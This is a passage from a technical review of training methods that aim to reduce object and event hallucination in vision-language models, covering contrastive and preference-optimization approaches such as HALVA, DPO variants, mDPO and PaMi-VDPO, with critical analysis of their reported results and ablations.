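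Jing and colleagues tried to support the link by replacing the picture with text. When they gave LLaVA's language model a list of the objects in each picture, it answered 99 to 100 per cent of the POPE questions correctly. They reasoned that if a picture's vectors resembled its caption, the model should do about as well with the picture. But the list contains the answers, so this is mostly a test of reading. When they gave the relations as text, the larger model's score rose from 56.4 to 84.3 per cent, but the smaller model's fell from 67.6 to 63.2. The smaller model also answered 85 to 87 per cent of the POPE questions correctly from pictures whose vectors were almost unrelated to their captions, so a language model can learn to use picture vectors that don't resemble text.

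Some experiments show that changing the picture vectors changes the output. HACL altered LLaVA's answers even though its contrastive loss acted only on the connector. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) reports that a small change to an image can flip a model's answer. Neither result shows that similarity to the true caption is what matters, since almost any change to the model's visual input could affect its answers.

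SANTA's results suggest that at least part of the benefit may instead come from keeping the model from losing abilities during fine-tuning. Adding a contrastive loss had its largest effect on VidHal, where accuracy was 51.0 per cent after plain fine-tuning and 82.1 after HACL. Matching videos to captions gives a model no practice in answering multiple-choice questions, so it probably preserved this ability rather than taught it. Action coverage and the Dream1k score also recovered to roughly their levels before fine-tuning, the first rising from 23.3 to 32.6 per cent and the second from 29.2 to 32.7.

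If the contrastive terms mainly limit the damage from fine-tuning on captions, simpler remedies might work as well. Chang and colleagues suggest mixing video questions into the training data. Adding these questions to the plain fine-tuning baseline would show whether the contrastive terms still help when the training data is also meant to preserve the model's earlier abilities. The control with mismatched pictures would be useful here too, applying the same contrastive losses to videos paired with the wrong captions.

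## Training a model to prefer the faithful description

HACL and SANTA compare vectors, so they may separate "carrying" from "riding" inside the model without changing which verb it writes. A more direct approach is to train the model to make a true text more probable relative to a false one.

### Lowering the odds of a false phrase

Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) did this one phrase at a time with a method called HALVA, described in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Data Augmented Contrastive Tuning*. Gemini Vision Pro wrote correct responses for images from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs. The researchers then replaced objects and their attributes with others that often occur in similar scenes but were not in the picture. In their example, a young man skateboarding in a skate park becomes a young woman rollerblading in a roller rink. The activity changes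 along with the objects, so some pairs contain a false event even though the method targets objects. The 21,500 training examples also include yes/no questions, whose false answer is the opposite of the true one.

If x is the picture and the instruction, and yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are the correct and false versions of the i-th changed phrase, the loss is

$$L_c = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x)}{p_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x) + p_\theta(y_i^- \mid x)}$$

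Only the N changed phrases in the two texts count toward the loss. In the bicycle example, a model that gives riding a probability of 9/14 and carrying 5/14 has a loss of 1.03. The loss would be 0.69 if the two verbs were equally probable, and 0.11 if carrying were nine times as probable as riding.

A model could lower this loss and become worse at everything else, so HALVA adds a second term that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, p_ref, on ordinary instructions xʳ and their correct answers yʳ:

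$$L = L_c + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{\text{ref}}(y_t^r \mid x^r)\,\log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t^r \mid x^r)}{p_\theta(y_t^r \mid x^r)}$$

Sarkar and colleagues describe this term as a KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A full KL divergence would include every possible token at each position, but the published formula includes only the tokens of the correct answer. If they trained with the published formula, the model could lower the term by making correct answers more probable, so the term would act partly as ordinary fine-tuning and not only as a limit on how much the model changes.

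The table shows results for LLaVA 1.5. HA-DPO is an earlier method that uses DPO. MME-Hall consists of yes/no questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects, with a maximum score of 800.

| Model | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented share of object mentions | Average length | MME-Hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 50.0% | 15.4% | 100.6 | 648.3 |
| With HA-DPO | 38.2% | 11.0% | 91.0 | 618.3 |
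| With HALVA | 41.4% | 11.7% | 92.2 | 665.0 |
| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 47.2% | 13.0% | 100.9 | 643.3 |
| With HALVA | 45.4% | 12.8% | 98.0 | 675.0 |

Sarkar and colleagues write that HALVA keeps descriptions as long as before, but their example is the larger model, whose descriptions barely improved. The smaller model's descriptions became 8 per cent shorter. If the risk per word stayed constant, this shortening alone would lower the share of descriptions with an invented object from 50 to 47 per cent, which is about three points of the 8.6-point drop. The larger model improved most on the yes/no questions and least in its descriptions.

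HALVA also stayed closer to the original model than HA-DPO did, and it did better on general tasks. That comparison is between whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term. The results in the table also don't include a model fine-tuned on the same correct responses without the false phrases.

### How DPO compares two answers

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, works on whole answers. If y_w is the better answer and y_l the worse one, the loss is

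$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability, and β is a constant, often 0.1. Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began.

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, explain where the formula comes from. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into the outcomes of contests, gives the probability that y_w beats y_l as σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the answers' scores. DPO uses as the score

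$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. This leaves the ordinary loss for a classifier that picks the better of two answers. The language model's probabilities serve as the classifier, so training the classifier also changes what the model writes.

Take the answers "a woman carries a bicycle up the stairs" and "a woman rides a bicycle up the stairs". Suppose the original model gives the first a probability of 0.0010 and the second 0.0018. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693, whichever answer the model favours. Now suppose training doubles the probability of the true sentence to 0.0020 and halves that of the false one to 0.0009. With β at 0.1, the loss is

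$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log \tfrac{1}{2})\big) = 0.626$$

The model could reach the same loss by halving the probability of the true sentence to 0.0005 and cutting that of the false one to an eighth, 0.000225. Both sentences would then be less probable, and the lost probability would go to texts outside the pair. Some of these may be true, such as "a woman lugs a bicycle up the stairs", but others, such as "a woman pushes a bicycle up the stairs", would describe another false event. Neither the loss nor HALVA's first term distinguishes between these outcomes, because both depend only on a ratio.

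A training step that makes the false answer less probable can easily make the true one less probable too, particularly when the two differ in a single action, because they share every other word and the model computes both with the same weights. One remedy is to add the plain fine-tuning loss on the better answer, but then some of any improvement may come from plain fine-tuning.

### Pairs written by another model

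A model can lower its DPO loss by learning any difference between the better answers and the worse ones. If a stronger model writes all the faithful descriptions and the model in training writes all the unfaithful ones, the two groups will also differ in vocabulary, sentence length and level of detail. The model in training can then learn to imitate the stronger model's style without checking anything against the picture.

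In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used plain fine-tuning to train LLaVA 1.5 on 10,000 detailed descriptions by the much stronger Qwen3-VL. On AMBER, a test of image description, the share of descriptions containing a hallucination doubled from 31.2 to 62.7 per cent, while the share of object mentions that were invented rose only from 7.6 to 9.2 per cent. If errors were independent, these figures would mean that the trained model mentioned about twice as many objects per description. It had apparently learned to imitate Qwen3-VL's level of detail without being able to see as much.

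Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, give a different reason to avoid outside text. They argue that if the original model would almost never write the preferred answer, its ratio in the DPO loss becomes so large that the gradient vanishes. That can't be true at the start of training, when the model being trained is identical to the original and every ratio is 1. A modified version of the argument does work, because the gradient can shrink before the preferred answer becomes likely. Suppose training raises the probability of an outside description from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. With β at 0.1 and the probability of the worse answer unchanged, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. The pair then has little further effect on training, even though the model would still almost never write that description.

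The best evidence comes from *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026). Its method, ViPSy, samples several descriptions and uses a judge model to pick the most and least faithful. When LLaVA 1.5 wrote the descriptions itself, training on these pairs with DPO reduced its average score over five hallucination measures from 25.2 to 3.7 (lower is better). When three stronger models wrote them instead, the average fell only to between 11.2 and 16.0. Both descriptions in a pair came from the same model, so a difference in style between better and worse descriptions can't explain this result. The result suggests that a model learns more from comparisons between texts it might actually write.

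### Preference training on events

Two tests of video hallucination, ELV-Halluc and HAVEN, come with their own training methods. ELV-Halluc, which tests for misplaced content in long videos, used preference training to reduce such errors. According to Huang and colleagues, it has about 4,800 video–text pairs from 200 videos and uses only yes/no questions. HAVEN has about 6,500 yes/no, multiple-choice and short-answer questions, of which 2,245 concern sequences of actions. Neither test includes captioning, so a higher score after training would not show that the model invented fewer events in its descriptions.

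Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, did examine full descriptions, focusing on arm and leg movements, such as which hand lifts the lid of a box. They built 125,000 pairs from expert-checked video captions. The worse caption in each pair has one type of error in one shot and is otherwise unchanged. It may leave out which hand a person used, swap left and right, or omit, slightly change or invent a movement.

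Ordinary DPO treats all of these alike. Wang and colleagues instead assign each error a severity S, from 0.5 for an unspecified hand to 2 for an invented action, and use the loss

$$-(1+\alpha S)\,\log \sigma(h_w - h_l - \gamma S)$$

where h_w and h_l are the two terms inside the DPO loss. For an invented action, the model has to put a wider gap between the captions, and the pair also counts for more.

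The test, FlexBench, checks captions against a list of facts about 660 video sequences. A language model grades each fact 1 or 0.5 for correct content, 0 for an omission, and −0.5 or −1 for a wrong or invented action. The overall score is a weighted average of these grades, with 60 per cent of the weight on actions and 40 per cent on postures and still limbs. The researchers also report the score with all negative grades set to zero. The difference between this score and the overall score is the amount deducted for errors. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three training runs.

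| Training | Credit for correct content | Deductions for errors | Overall score | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 6.1 | 19.6 | 1,391 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 29.9 | 8.8 | 21.1 | 1,634 |
| DPO | 28.9 | 9.2 | 19.7 | 1,572 |
| Graded DPO | 30.5 | 7.5 | 23.1 | 1,610 |

All the preference methods included the plain fine-tuning loss on the better captions, so plain fine-tuning (the second row) is the right control. Adding ordinary DPO lowered the overall score by 1.4 points, mainly because of lower scores on postures and still limbs, although the captions covered sequences of actions better. Grading the errors by severity raised the overall score two points above plain fine-tuning and reduced deductions by 1.3 points. The standard deviation of the overall score between runs was at most about 0.3 points, so the two-point gain is good evidence that the wrong captions helped.

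However, every trained version had larger deductions than the untrained model, as did the trained versions of the other two models in the study. In LLaVA-2-8B, deductions rose from 1.2 to 6.4 points with graded DPO, as captions grew from 605 to 1,405 words and credit rose from 23.2 to 31.8. The 21.3 per cent reduction in the weighted hallucination rate that Wang and colleagues highlight is relative to ordinary DPO.

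Part of the increase may come from the scoring. The share of Qwen3-8B's captions that followed the requested division into shots rose from 37 per cent before training to 90 per cent afterwards, so more of their statements may have become specific enough to be marked wrong. The grades also depend on a list of true facts, so an invented action unrelated to any of those facts might not be counted. Graded preference training made longer captions more accurate than plain fine-tuning did, but the results do not show that it reduced the total number of invented actions.

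It is also unclear whether the model learned to compare captions with the video or just to recognise altered captions from their wording. People asked to identify the altered captions were right 49.6 per cent of the time, which rules out an obvious difference in style. A text-only model trained on the pairs might still find a subtler difference, but the researchers didn't report such a test. They also didn't compare graded severity with a fixed margin of similar size, which might work just as well.

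### What the image studies add

Studies of images offer more detailed ablations, but they mostly measure object hallucination rather than event hallucination. Qiu and colleagues examined a common problem with preference data. In many pairs, the worse answer is so clearly wrong that the model quickly learns to reject it, then keeps fitting these easy pairs instead of learning from harder ones. Their method, DA-DPO, has CLIP and LLaVA each score both answers in a pair, and estimates how easy the pair is from the gap between the two answers' scores. Easy pairs get a larger β, so their loss flattens after a smaller change in the model.

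The table shows their results on AMBER, where coverage refers to objects.

| Model and training | Invented share of object mentions | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| With DPO | 5.5% | 35.7% | 58.4% |
| With DA-DPO | 4.3% | 28.0% | 57.4% |
| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 7.1% | 33.9% | 52.4% |
| With DPO | 6.6% | 45.7% | 61.9% |
| With DA-DPO | 5.1% | 32.2% | 59.0% |
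| LLaVA-OneVision, 7B | 8.4% | 70.4% | 74.8% |
| With DPO | 7.7% | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| With DA-DPO | 7.0% | 51.8% | 64.1% |

After ordinary DPO, the 13B model wrote many more descriptions with an error, even though each object it mentioned was slightly more likely to be real. It mentioned more objects overall, as the higher coverage shows. LLaVA-OneVision's coverage fell, so part of its improvement must come from leaving things out. DA-DPO improved both accuracy and coverage in the two LLaVA 1.5 models, which is stronger evidence than a lower error rate alone.

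Qiu and colleagues also sorted the data into four quarters by difficulty and trained LLaVA 1.5 separately on each. When they used CLIP to measure difficulty, training on the hardest quarter lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object on another test, Object HalBench, from 54.7 to 41.3 per cent. Training on the easiest quarter lowered it only to 52.7 per cent. This fits the idea that a model learns little from wrong answers it can already reject, but sorting by LLaVA's own probabilities produced no such trend.

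In P2-DPO, the model writes both answers itself, the better one from a clear or enlarged view of the picture and the worse one from a damaged view. Some of the training also alters the picture. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with DPO on human-corrected answers to the same prompts. The human corrections lowered LLaVA 1.5's share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 36.4 to 34.5 per cent, while P2-DPO lowered it to 26.7. The ablation table lists 29.3 for what should be the same model, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the human corrections slightly raised the share, from 29.0 to 29.3 per cent, while P2-DPO lowered it to 24.9. They don't report coverage.

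Nam and Jeong compared a range of methods on LLaVA 1.5 7B. The table shows a selection. HallusionBench consists of yes/no questions about images.

| Method | Source of the pairs | Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | Descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.3% | 36.8% | 46.8% |
| HALVA | False phrases put into correct responses | 41.3% | 33.3% | 48.8% |
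| POVID | False content put into correct responses | 31.6% | 28.7% | 46.5% |
| RLAIF-V | The model's own answers, sorted by a judge | 8.6% | 15.8% | 35.1% |
| SENTINEL | The model's own answers, checked by object detectors | 5.3% | 13.6% | 47.6% |
| ViPSy | The model's own answers, written with a visual hint and sorted by a judge | 4.0% | 9.6% | 48.1% |

Methods that sort the model's own answers did much better on descriptions than methods that insert errors into correct answers. The ranking was quite different on yes/no questions. HALVA did best on these even though its descriptions had the most errors, while RLAIF-V lost almost 12 points on them despite cutting the share of faulty descriptions on Object HalBench by five-sixths.

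ViPSy's distinguishing feature is a visual hint, a list of objects that recur when an image generator redraws the picture from the model's own captions. Without the hint, the average over the five hallucination measures still fell from 25.2 to 7.1, so sampling and sorting produced about 84 per cent of the full improvement. ViPSy improved newer models less, lowering the average from 9.5 to 8.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 8.7 to 6.8 for InternVL3.5-8B. Nam and Jeong do not compare coverage, so some models with the lowest error rates may mention fewer objects.

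### Better descriptions without better answers

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, report a clear case where descriptions improved but yes/no answers did not. Their method, APASI, uses the model's own description, errors included, as the better answer. It creates the worse answer by replacing about a fifth of the sentences, choosing later ones more often. Each new sentence begins by mentioning an absent object that often appears alongside the objects in the description, and the model completes the sentence without seeing the picture.

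Training LLaVA 1.5 on 23,000 such pairs lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 51.0 to 38.1 per cent. Its F1 on POPE, the yes/no test about objects, fell from 85.9 to 85.6. With 130,000 pairs, the share fell to 23.2 per cent and F1 to 85.0. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop in F1 to the training goal, which doesn't include answering questions. A model that has learned to leave out doubtful objects might also answer "no" more often, which could lower F1 even if it recognises objects just as well. They don't report how often the model answered "yes".

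They then told the models to describe the image before answering. This raised the original model's F1 to 86.9 and that of the model trained on 130,000 pairs to 87.4. The trained model's better descriptions apparently helped it here, but only by half a point, so the main finding is that a large improvement in descriptions left yes/no performance almost unchanged.

The ablations show how much the wrong text matters:

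| How the worse answer was made | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.0% |
| New sentence about an object that often appears in such scenes | 38.1% |
| New sentence about a random absent object | 44.4% |
| Only the object's name replaced | 49.6% |
| New sentence written without naming an absent object | 66.7% |

Replacing only the name hardly helped, perhaps because the rest of the sentence no longer made sense, which made the error easy to spot. The method in the last row did worse than no training. Without an absent object to start from, the model sometimes wrote sentences that weren't false, and training then taught it to avoid them.

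Lu and colleagues began the inserted sentences with fixed phrases such as "There is a" or "In the background", followed by the object. The model may partly have learned to avoid sentences that begin this way, which would remove real objects along with invented ones. The results don't include coverage, which would show whether this happened, or any measure of actions. In the paper's example, the trained model no longer adds a nonexistent dining table and chairs, but it describes a cat as "walking or jumping" across a couch, and counting objects doesn't measure whether either verb is right.

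### Checking a description by asking the model

Chen and colleagues had LLaVA 1.5 describe 500 COCO images and identified the objects it had invented. They then asked the same model whether each of these objects was in the picture. If it answered no, they deleted the object from the description. This lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 49.0 to 36.0 per cent, and the share of object mentions that were invented from 14.3 to 9.3 per cent.

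The model rejected between 35 and 39 per cent of the objects it had invented, as calculated from the second pair of figures. That rate is high enough to be useful, but the model still confirmed more than three-fifths of its inventions. The researchers asked only about absent objects, so a model that always answered no would have got a perfect score. To show that recognition is better than description, they would also have needed to ask about objects that were present and count how many the model wrongly rejected.

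Their training method, OSCAR, builds on this ability. The model writes a description one sentence at a time and explores several continuations of each. Each sentence's score is the probability that the model answers "no" when asked whether the sentence mentions absent objects. The method also completes each description and gives it a second score, which is zero if the description mentions an object missing from the dataset's labels and is otherwise the model's rating of its quality. The highest- and lowest-scoring texts become pairs for DPO, and the trained model then generates the next round of pairs.

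One round of training lowered LLaVA 1.5's share of descriptions with an invented object from 49.0 to 32.0 per cent. The share fell only to 45.6 per cent when the model's own check was the sole score, and to 44.0 per cent with just the labels and the quality rating. The check therefore helps little by itself, though it helps a lot when combined with the other two. After three rounds, the share was 27.6 per cent. POPE F1 rose slightly, from 85.9 to 86.2, but coverage on AMBER fell from 49.6 to 45.7 per cent, so the model left out more of what the images showed.

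Chen and colleagues also tested whether the wrong texts were necessary by plain fine-tuning on 10,000 of the preferred texts alone. On AMBER, 15.4 per cent of the resulting model's descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 31.2 per cent before training and 17.2 per cent after three rounds of DPO. With either method, 4.5 per cent of object mentions were invented. Plain fine-tuning on well-chosen text seems to have reduced errors about as much as training on pairs, but the two methods can't be ranked without a coverage figure for the fine-tuned model.

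This only partly supports discriminative training. Recognition can help select what a model should learn to write. But LLaVA sometimes described an object that wasn't in the image, then correctly answered "no" when asked whether it was there. More practice at yes/no questions would not fix those errors, because the model could already answer correctly and didn't use that ability while writing. More often, it wrongly answered "yes". Better recognition might help in those cases, and training on hard negatives could provide it. But the comparison with plain fine-tuning gives no evidence that the model also needs to see the rejected descriptions.

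OSCAR's check covers only objects. Extending the method to events would require a model that can reject false actions in its own descriptions, but in the tests by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was much worse at finding false sentences in its own video captions than in other models' captions.

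## Training with altered images and videos

In ordinary preference training, both answers in a pair go with the same image, so a model can learn which kind of text the judges preferred without using the image. For example, if the preferred answers in a dataset are usually more cautious, the model can learn to write cautiously about everything. Several groups have tried to block this shortcut by altering the image or video.

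### Preference training without the pictures

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested whether preference training depends on the images by removing them. They first used DPO to train Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset that compares answers from 12 vision-language models. They then repeated the training with the same questions and answers but no images. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6, the model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly higher.

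DPO with images had barely worked either, which makes the result less striking. DPO with images raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28 and lowered its hallucination rate from 0.58 to 0.56, a difference of about two answers out of 96. If two training runs both change the scores very little, their results will look alike whatever the model learned. The experiment shows that the images made no measurable difference for one small model and one dataset. Repeating it with data on which DPO works well would be more informative.

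Two later papers have adopted the conclusion without replicating the experiment. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that preferences between answers cannot guarantee that a model reads the picture accurately, and *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) cites mDPO's finding as part of a central challenge for the field.

### One answer with two pictures

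Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the answer fixed and change the picture. If V_w is the original picture, V_l an altered one, T the question and y_w the better answer, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid V_w, T)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid V_w, T)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid V_l, T)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid V_l, T)}\right)$$

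This is the DPO loss with two pictures in place of two answers. Because the text is the same in both terms, the language prior cancels, and the model can lower the loss only by responding to the picture in some way. For example, if training doubles the probability of "a woman carries a bicycle up the stairs" for every picture, both ratios are 2 and the loss stays at 0.693. If training doubles the probability for the original picture and halves it for the altered one, the loss falls to 0.626 (with β at 0.1).

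However, the model doesn't necessarily have to respond to the event. The researchers use a random crop of less than 20 per cent of the original as V_l. A model could learn to recognise crops and give every detailed answer about them a lower probability, without learning to tell carrying from riding.

The full method adds this loss and a third term, called an anchor, to ordinary DPO. The anchor penalises the model if the better answer becomes less probable than it was before training. The table shows the results, where coverage again refers to objects.

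| Model and training | Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | Descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) | Coverage (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, 3B | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| With DPO | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| With mDPO | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| With DPO | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| With mDPO | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Bunny's coverage fell by eight points, so it avoided some errors because its descriptions included less. LLaVA's coverage stayed slightly above its starting level, so its improvement is more convincing.

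In the ablation with Bunny, adding only the image loss to DPO lowered the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object from 44.3 to 34.3 per cent. Adding only the anchor lowered it to 40.3, and adding both lowered it to 27.0. When the researchers used a random, unrelated picture instead of a crop, the share was 40.7 per cent, no better than with the anchor alone, presumably because an unrelated picture is too easy to reject.

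On MMHal-Bench, about half of mDPO's advantage over DPO came from questions with a false premise, such as one about an object that isn't in the image. Bunny's average score on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17. The benchmark has only 12 of them, and rejecting a false premise is closer to answering a yes/no question than to describing a scene.

*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the loss to several rejected images. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) instead uses the answer the model gives without the image as the rejected one. This targets the language prior directly, but the preferred and rejected answers again differ in wording, so the model could learn to recognise blind answers by their wording alone.

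### Ranking several pictures

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, worried that models were learning to detect damaged pictures. Their method, JoMPO, uses pairs of real pictures that look similar but differ in one respect, such as a butterfly facing left in one and right in the other. They searched about 17 million images for pairs that CLIP's image encoder represents almost identically but DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, represents differently. GPT-4o then wrote a question and a separate correct answer for each picture, with similar wording apart from the difference. This produced about 5,000 pairs.

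For each answer, the model has to rank three conditions. The answer should be most probable with its own picture, less probable with no picture, and least probable with the other picture. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the DPO scores of the answer under these conditions, the ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log\left(\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}}\right)$$

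The first fraction is the probability of ranking the matching picture first, and the second is the probability of ranking the "no picture" option above the wrong picture. Before training, all three scores are zero, so the probability of the correct order is 1/6.

JoMPO applies this loss to both answers and also uses ordinary DPO in both directions. Each answer is therefore right for one picture and wrong for the other. This cancels the language prior, so always preferring "left" to "right" doesn't help the model.

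The table shows Kim and Yoon's results for LLaVA 1.5 7B. All three trained versions used the new pairs. The third row shows DPO with mDPO's cropped pictures added.

| Training | Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | Invented share of object mentions (Object HalBench) | Descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) | Coverage (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 15.9% | 34.7% | 51.6% |
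| DPO | 28.3% | 14.6% | 26.8% | 59.0% |
| DPO and cropped pictures | 26.0% | 13.6% | 23.0% | 57.6% |
| JoMPO | 12.3% | 6.9% | 20.8% | 58.9% |

The third row is the closest thing here to an independent test of mDPO's remedy. Training with cropped images lowered the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object by 2.3 points more than DPO did, compared with 13.3 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment on the same model. The comparison isn't exact, because the training data differ and Kim and Yoon don't mention using the anchor. One possible reason for the smaller gain is that GPT-4o wrote both answers in the same style, so DPO already had fewer differences in wording to exploit.

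JoMPO did much better than either alternative on Object HalBench and kept coverage high. Removing the ranking raised the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 20.8 to 24.0 per cent, while removing the exchange of roles raised it only to 21.3. Kim and Yoon also compared ways of choosing the wrong picture without the rest of JoMPO. Carefully matched pictures made little difference by themselves, as models trained with them scored 2.44 on MMHal-Bench, against 2.42 with crops and 2.35 with random pictures.

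JoMPO also began with two rounds of plain fine-tuning, and the results don't include a model with only that training. Its nine types of visual difference include direction, state and relative position, which matter for events, but the description tests count objects.

### Videos that no longer fit the answer

In *PaMi-VDPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to video. They keep a correct answer fixed and train the model to assign it a higher probability with the original clip than with an altered one. They can alter the clip by cropping, shuffling or reversing its frames, changing the frame rate, or replacing it with another clip from the same long video or from a different video.

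An answer can remain correct after a video is altered. Reversing a clip of a woman carrying a red bicycle up the stairs makes "she is going up" look wrong, but "the bicycle is red" is still right. In the second case, training would make a correct answer less probable for a video that supports it. Ding and colleagues call this false rejection. To test its effect, they trained with shuffled clips on 3,000 questions about time and motion, and separately on 3,000 randomly chosen questions. Training was more stable on the first set, where shuffling was more likely to make the answer wrong.

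Their full method, PaMi-VDPO, makes two altered clips for each question and gives more weight to the one that changes the model's output more. If R is the log ratio in the DPO loss and d₁ and d₂ measure how far each clip moves the output, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,R(y \mid V_w) - \alpha_1 R(y \mid V_1) - \alpha_2 R(y \mid V_2)\,]\big), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{d_i}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}}$$

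The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed log 2 for two probability distributions. Unless the researchers sum it over many words, each weight lies between a third and two thirds, so a falsely rejected clip still has considerable influence.

The table compares training methods on about 10,000 examples, starting from LLaVA-OneVision 7B. "Basic" questions in VideoHallucer ask about what the video shows.

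| Training | VideoHallucer, basic | VideoHallucer, hallucination | VideoHallucer, both right | EventHallusion, yes/no | EventHallusion, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 60.8% | 48.5% | 61.3% | 33.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 85.1% | 61.1% | 50.1% | 66.0% | 30.7% |
| DPO on answers | 81.9% | 66.2% | 51.2% | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| One altered clip (VDPO) | 75.5% | 67.9% | 51.1% | 67.2% | 32.7% |
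| Two altered clips (PaMi-VDPO) | 82.8% | 69.9% | 53.8% | 67.9% | 38.5% |

With one altered clip, the model got better at rejecting false statements, but it got worse at accepting true ones by a slightly larger amount. Its average over the two kinds of question fell from 72.5 to 71.7 per cent, so it had mostly become more inclined to say no. PaMi-VDPO raised the average to 76.4 per cent, which a change in answer bias alone would not explain.

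PaMi-VDPO was also the only method that improved the descriptions. The gain of 5.3 points is about 16 of the 302 descriptions, so some of it could be chance. But a second model, LongVA, improved more, from 22.2 to 34.8 per cent, compared with 25.9 per cent for DPO. However, the score doesn't count invented events. In one example, a man is asleep on the floor of a gym. The DPO-trained model describes a stretching routine, while the PaMi-VDPO model says he is resting or recovering from a workout. GPT-4o accepted the second description, although the stated true event doesn't include a workout.

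The ablation suggests that most of the benefit comes from using two different alterations. On VideoHallucer, one altered clip raised the overall score by 2.6 points, two equally weighted clips raised it by 4.6, and two clips weighted by output raised it by 5.3. Clips that differed too obviously from the original raised it by only 0.2.

### The same question with different answers

In their survey of video hallucination, Huang and colleagues recommend counterfactual training to separate visual evidence from prior expectations. A different group, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), built such training data for *Taming Hallucinations* by editing real videos. Their edits include removing an object halfway through a clip, replacing it with another, and making something move in a physically impossible way. The editing system passes a description of each change to the model that writes the questions,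 which helps that model describe oddities it might otherwise miss.

In the first stage of training, the model learns from 104,000 questions and answers about original and edited videos, using the plain fine-tuning loss. In the second stage, it answers 20,000 multiple-choice questions, each asked about both an original video and its edited version. The options are the same for both videos, but the correct answer differs. The model receives one reward for choosing correctly and another for following the required format.

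The edited videos are harder, so the two halves of a pair don't contribute equally to this reinforcement learning. If a fraction a of the model's answers to a question is correct, the average size of the learning signal is

$$S = 2\sqrt{a(1-a)}$$

The signal is 0.6 when 90 per cent of answers are correct and 1 when 50 per cent are. The method, DNA-Train, rescales both to their mean, in this case 0.8. This raised the score on the paired test by only about two points compared with the same training without rescaling.

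The ablation on training data is the most useful part of the paper. In the paired test, the model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both versions of a video.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EventHallusion | Paired test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 52.8% |
| Original videos only | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| Edited videos only | 57.5% | 13.1% |
| Both | 49.0% | 70.6% |

Training only on edited videos raised the EventHallusion score by 24 points, but performance on the paired test collapsed. The model had apparently replaced its old prior with a new one, that every video contains something strange. The new prior helps on EventHallusion, which often tests whether a model will wrongly report a common event. A large gain on EventHallusion therefore doesn't show that a model bases its answers more closely on the video.

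The paired test isn't conclusive either. The researchers made it with the same kind of editing as the training data. In many pairs, the ordinary answer is right for the original video and the strange answer is right for the edited one, so a model could do well by noticing signs of editing and choosing the strange answer. Testing on pairs of unedited videos would rule this out.

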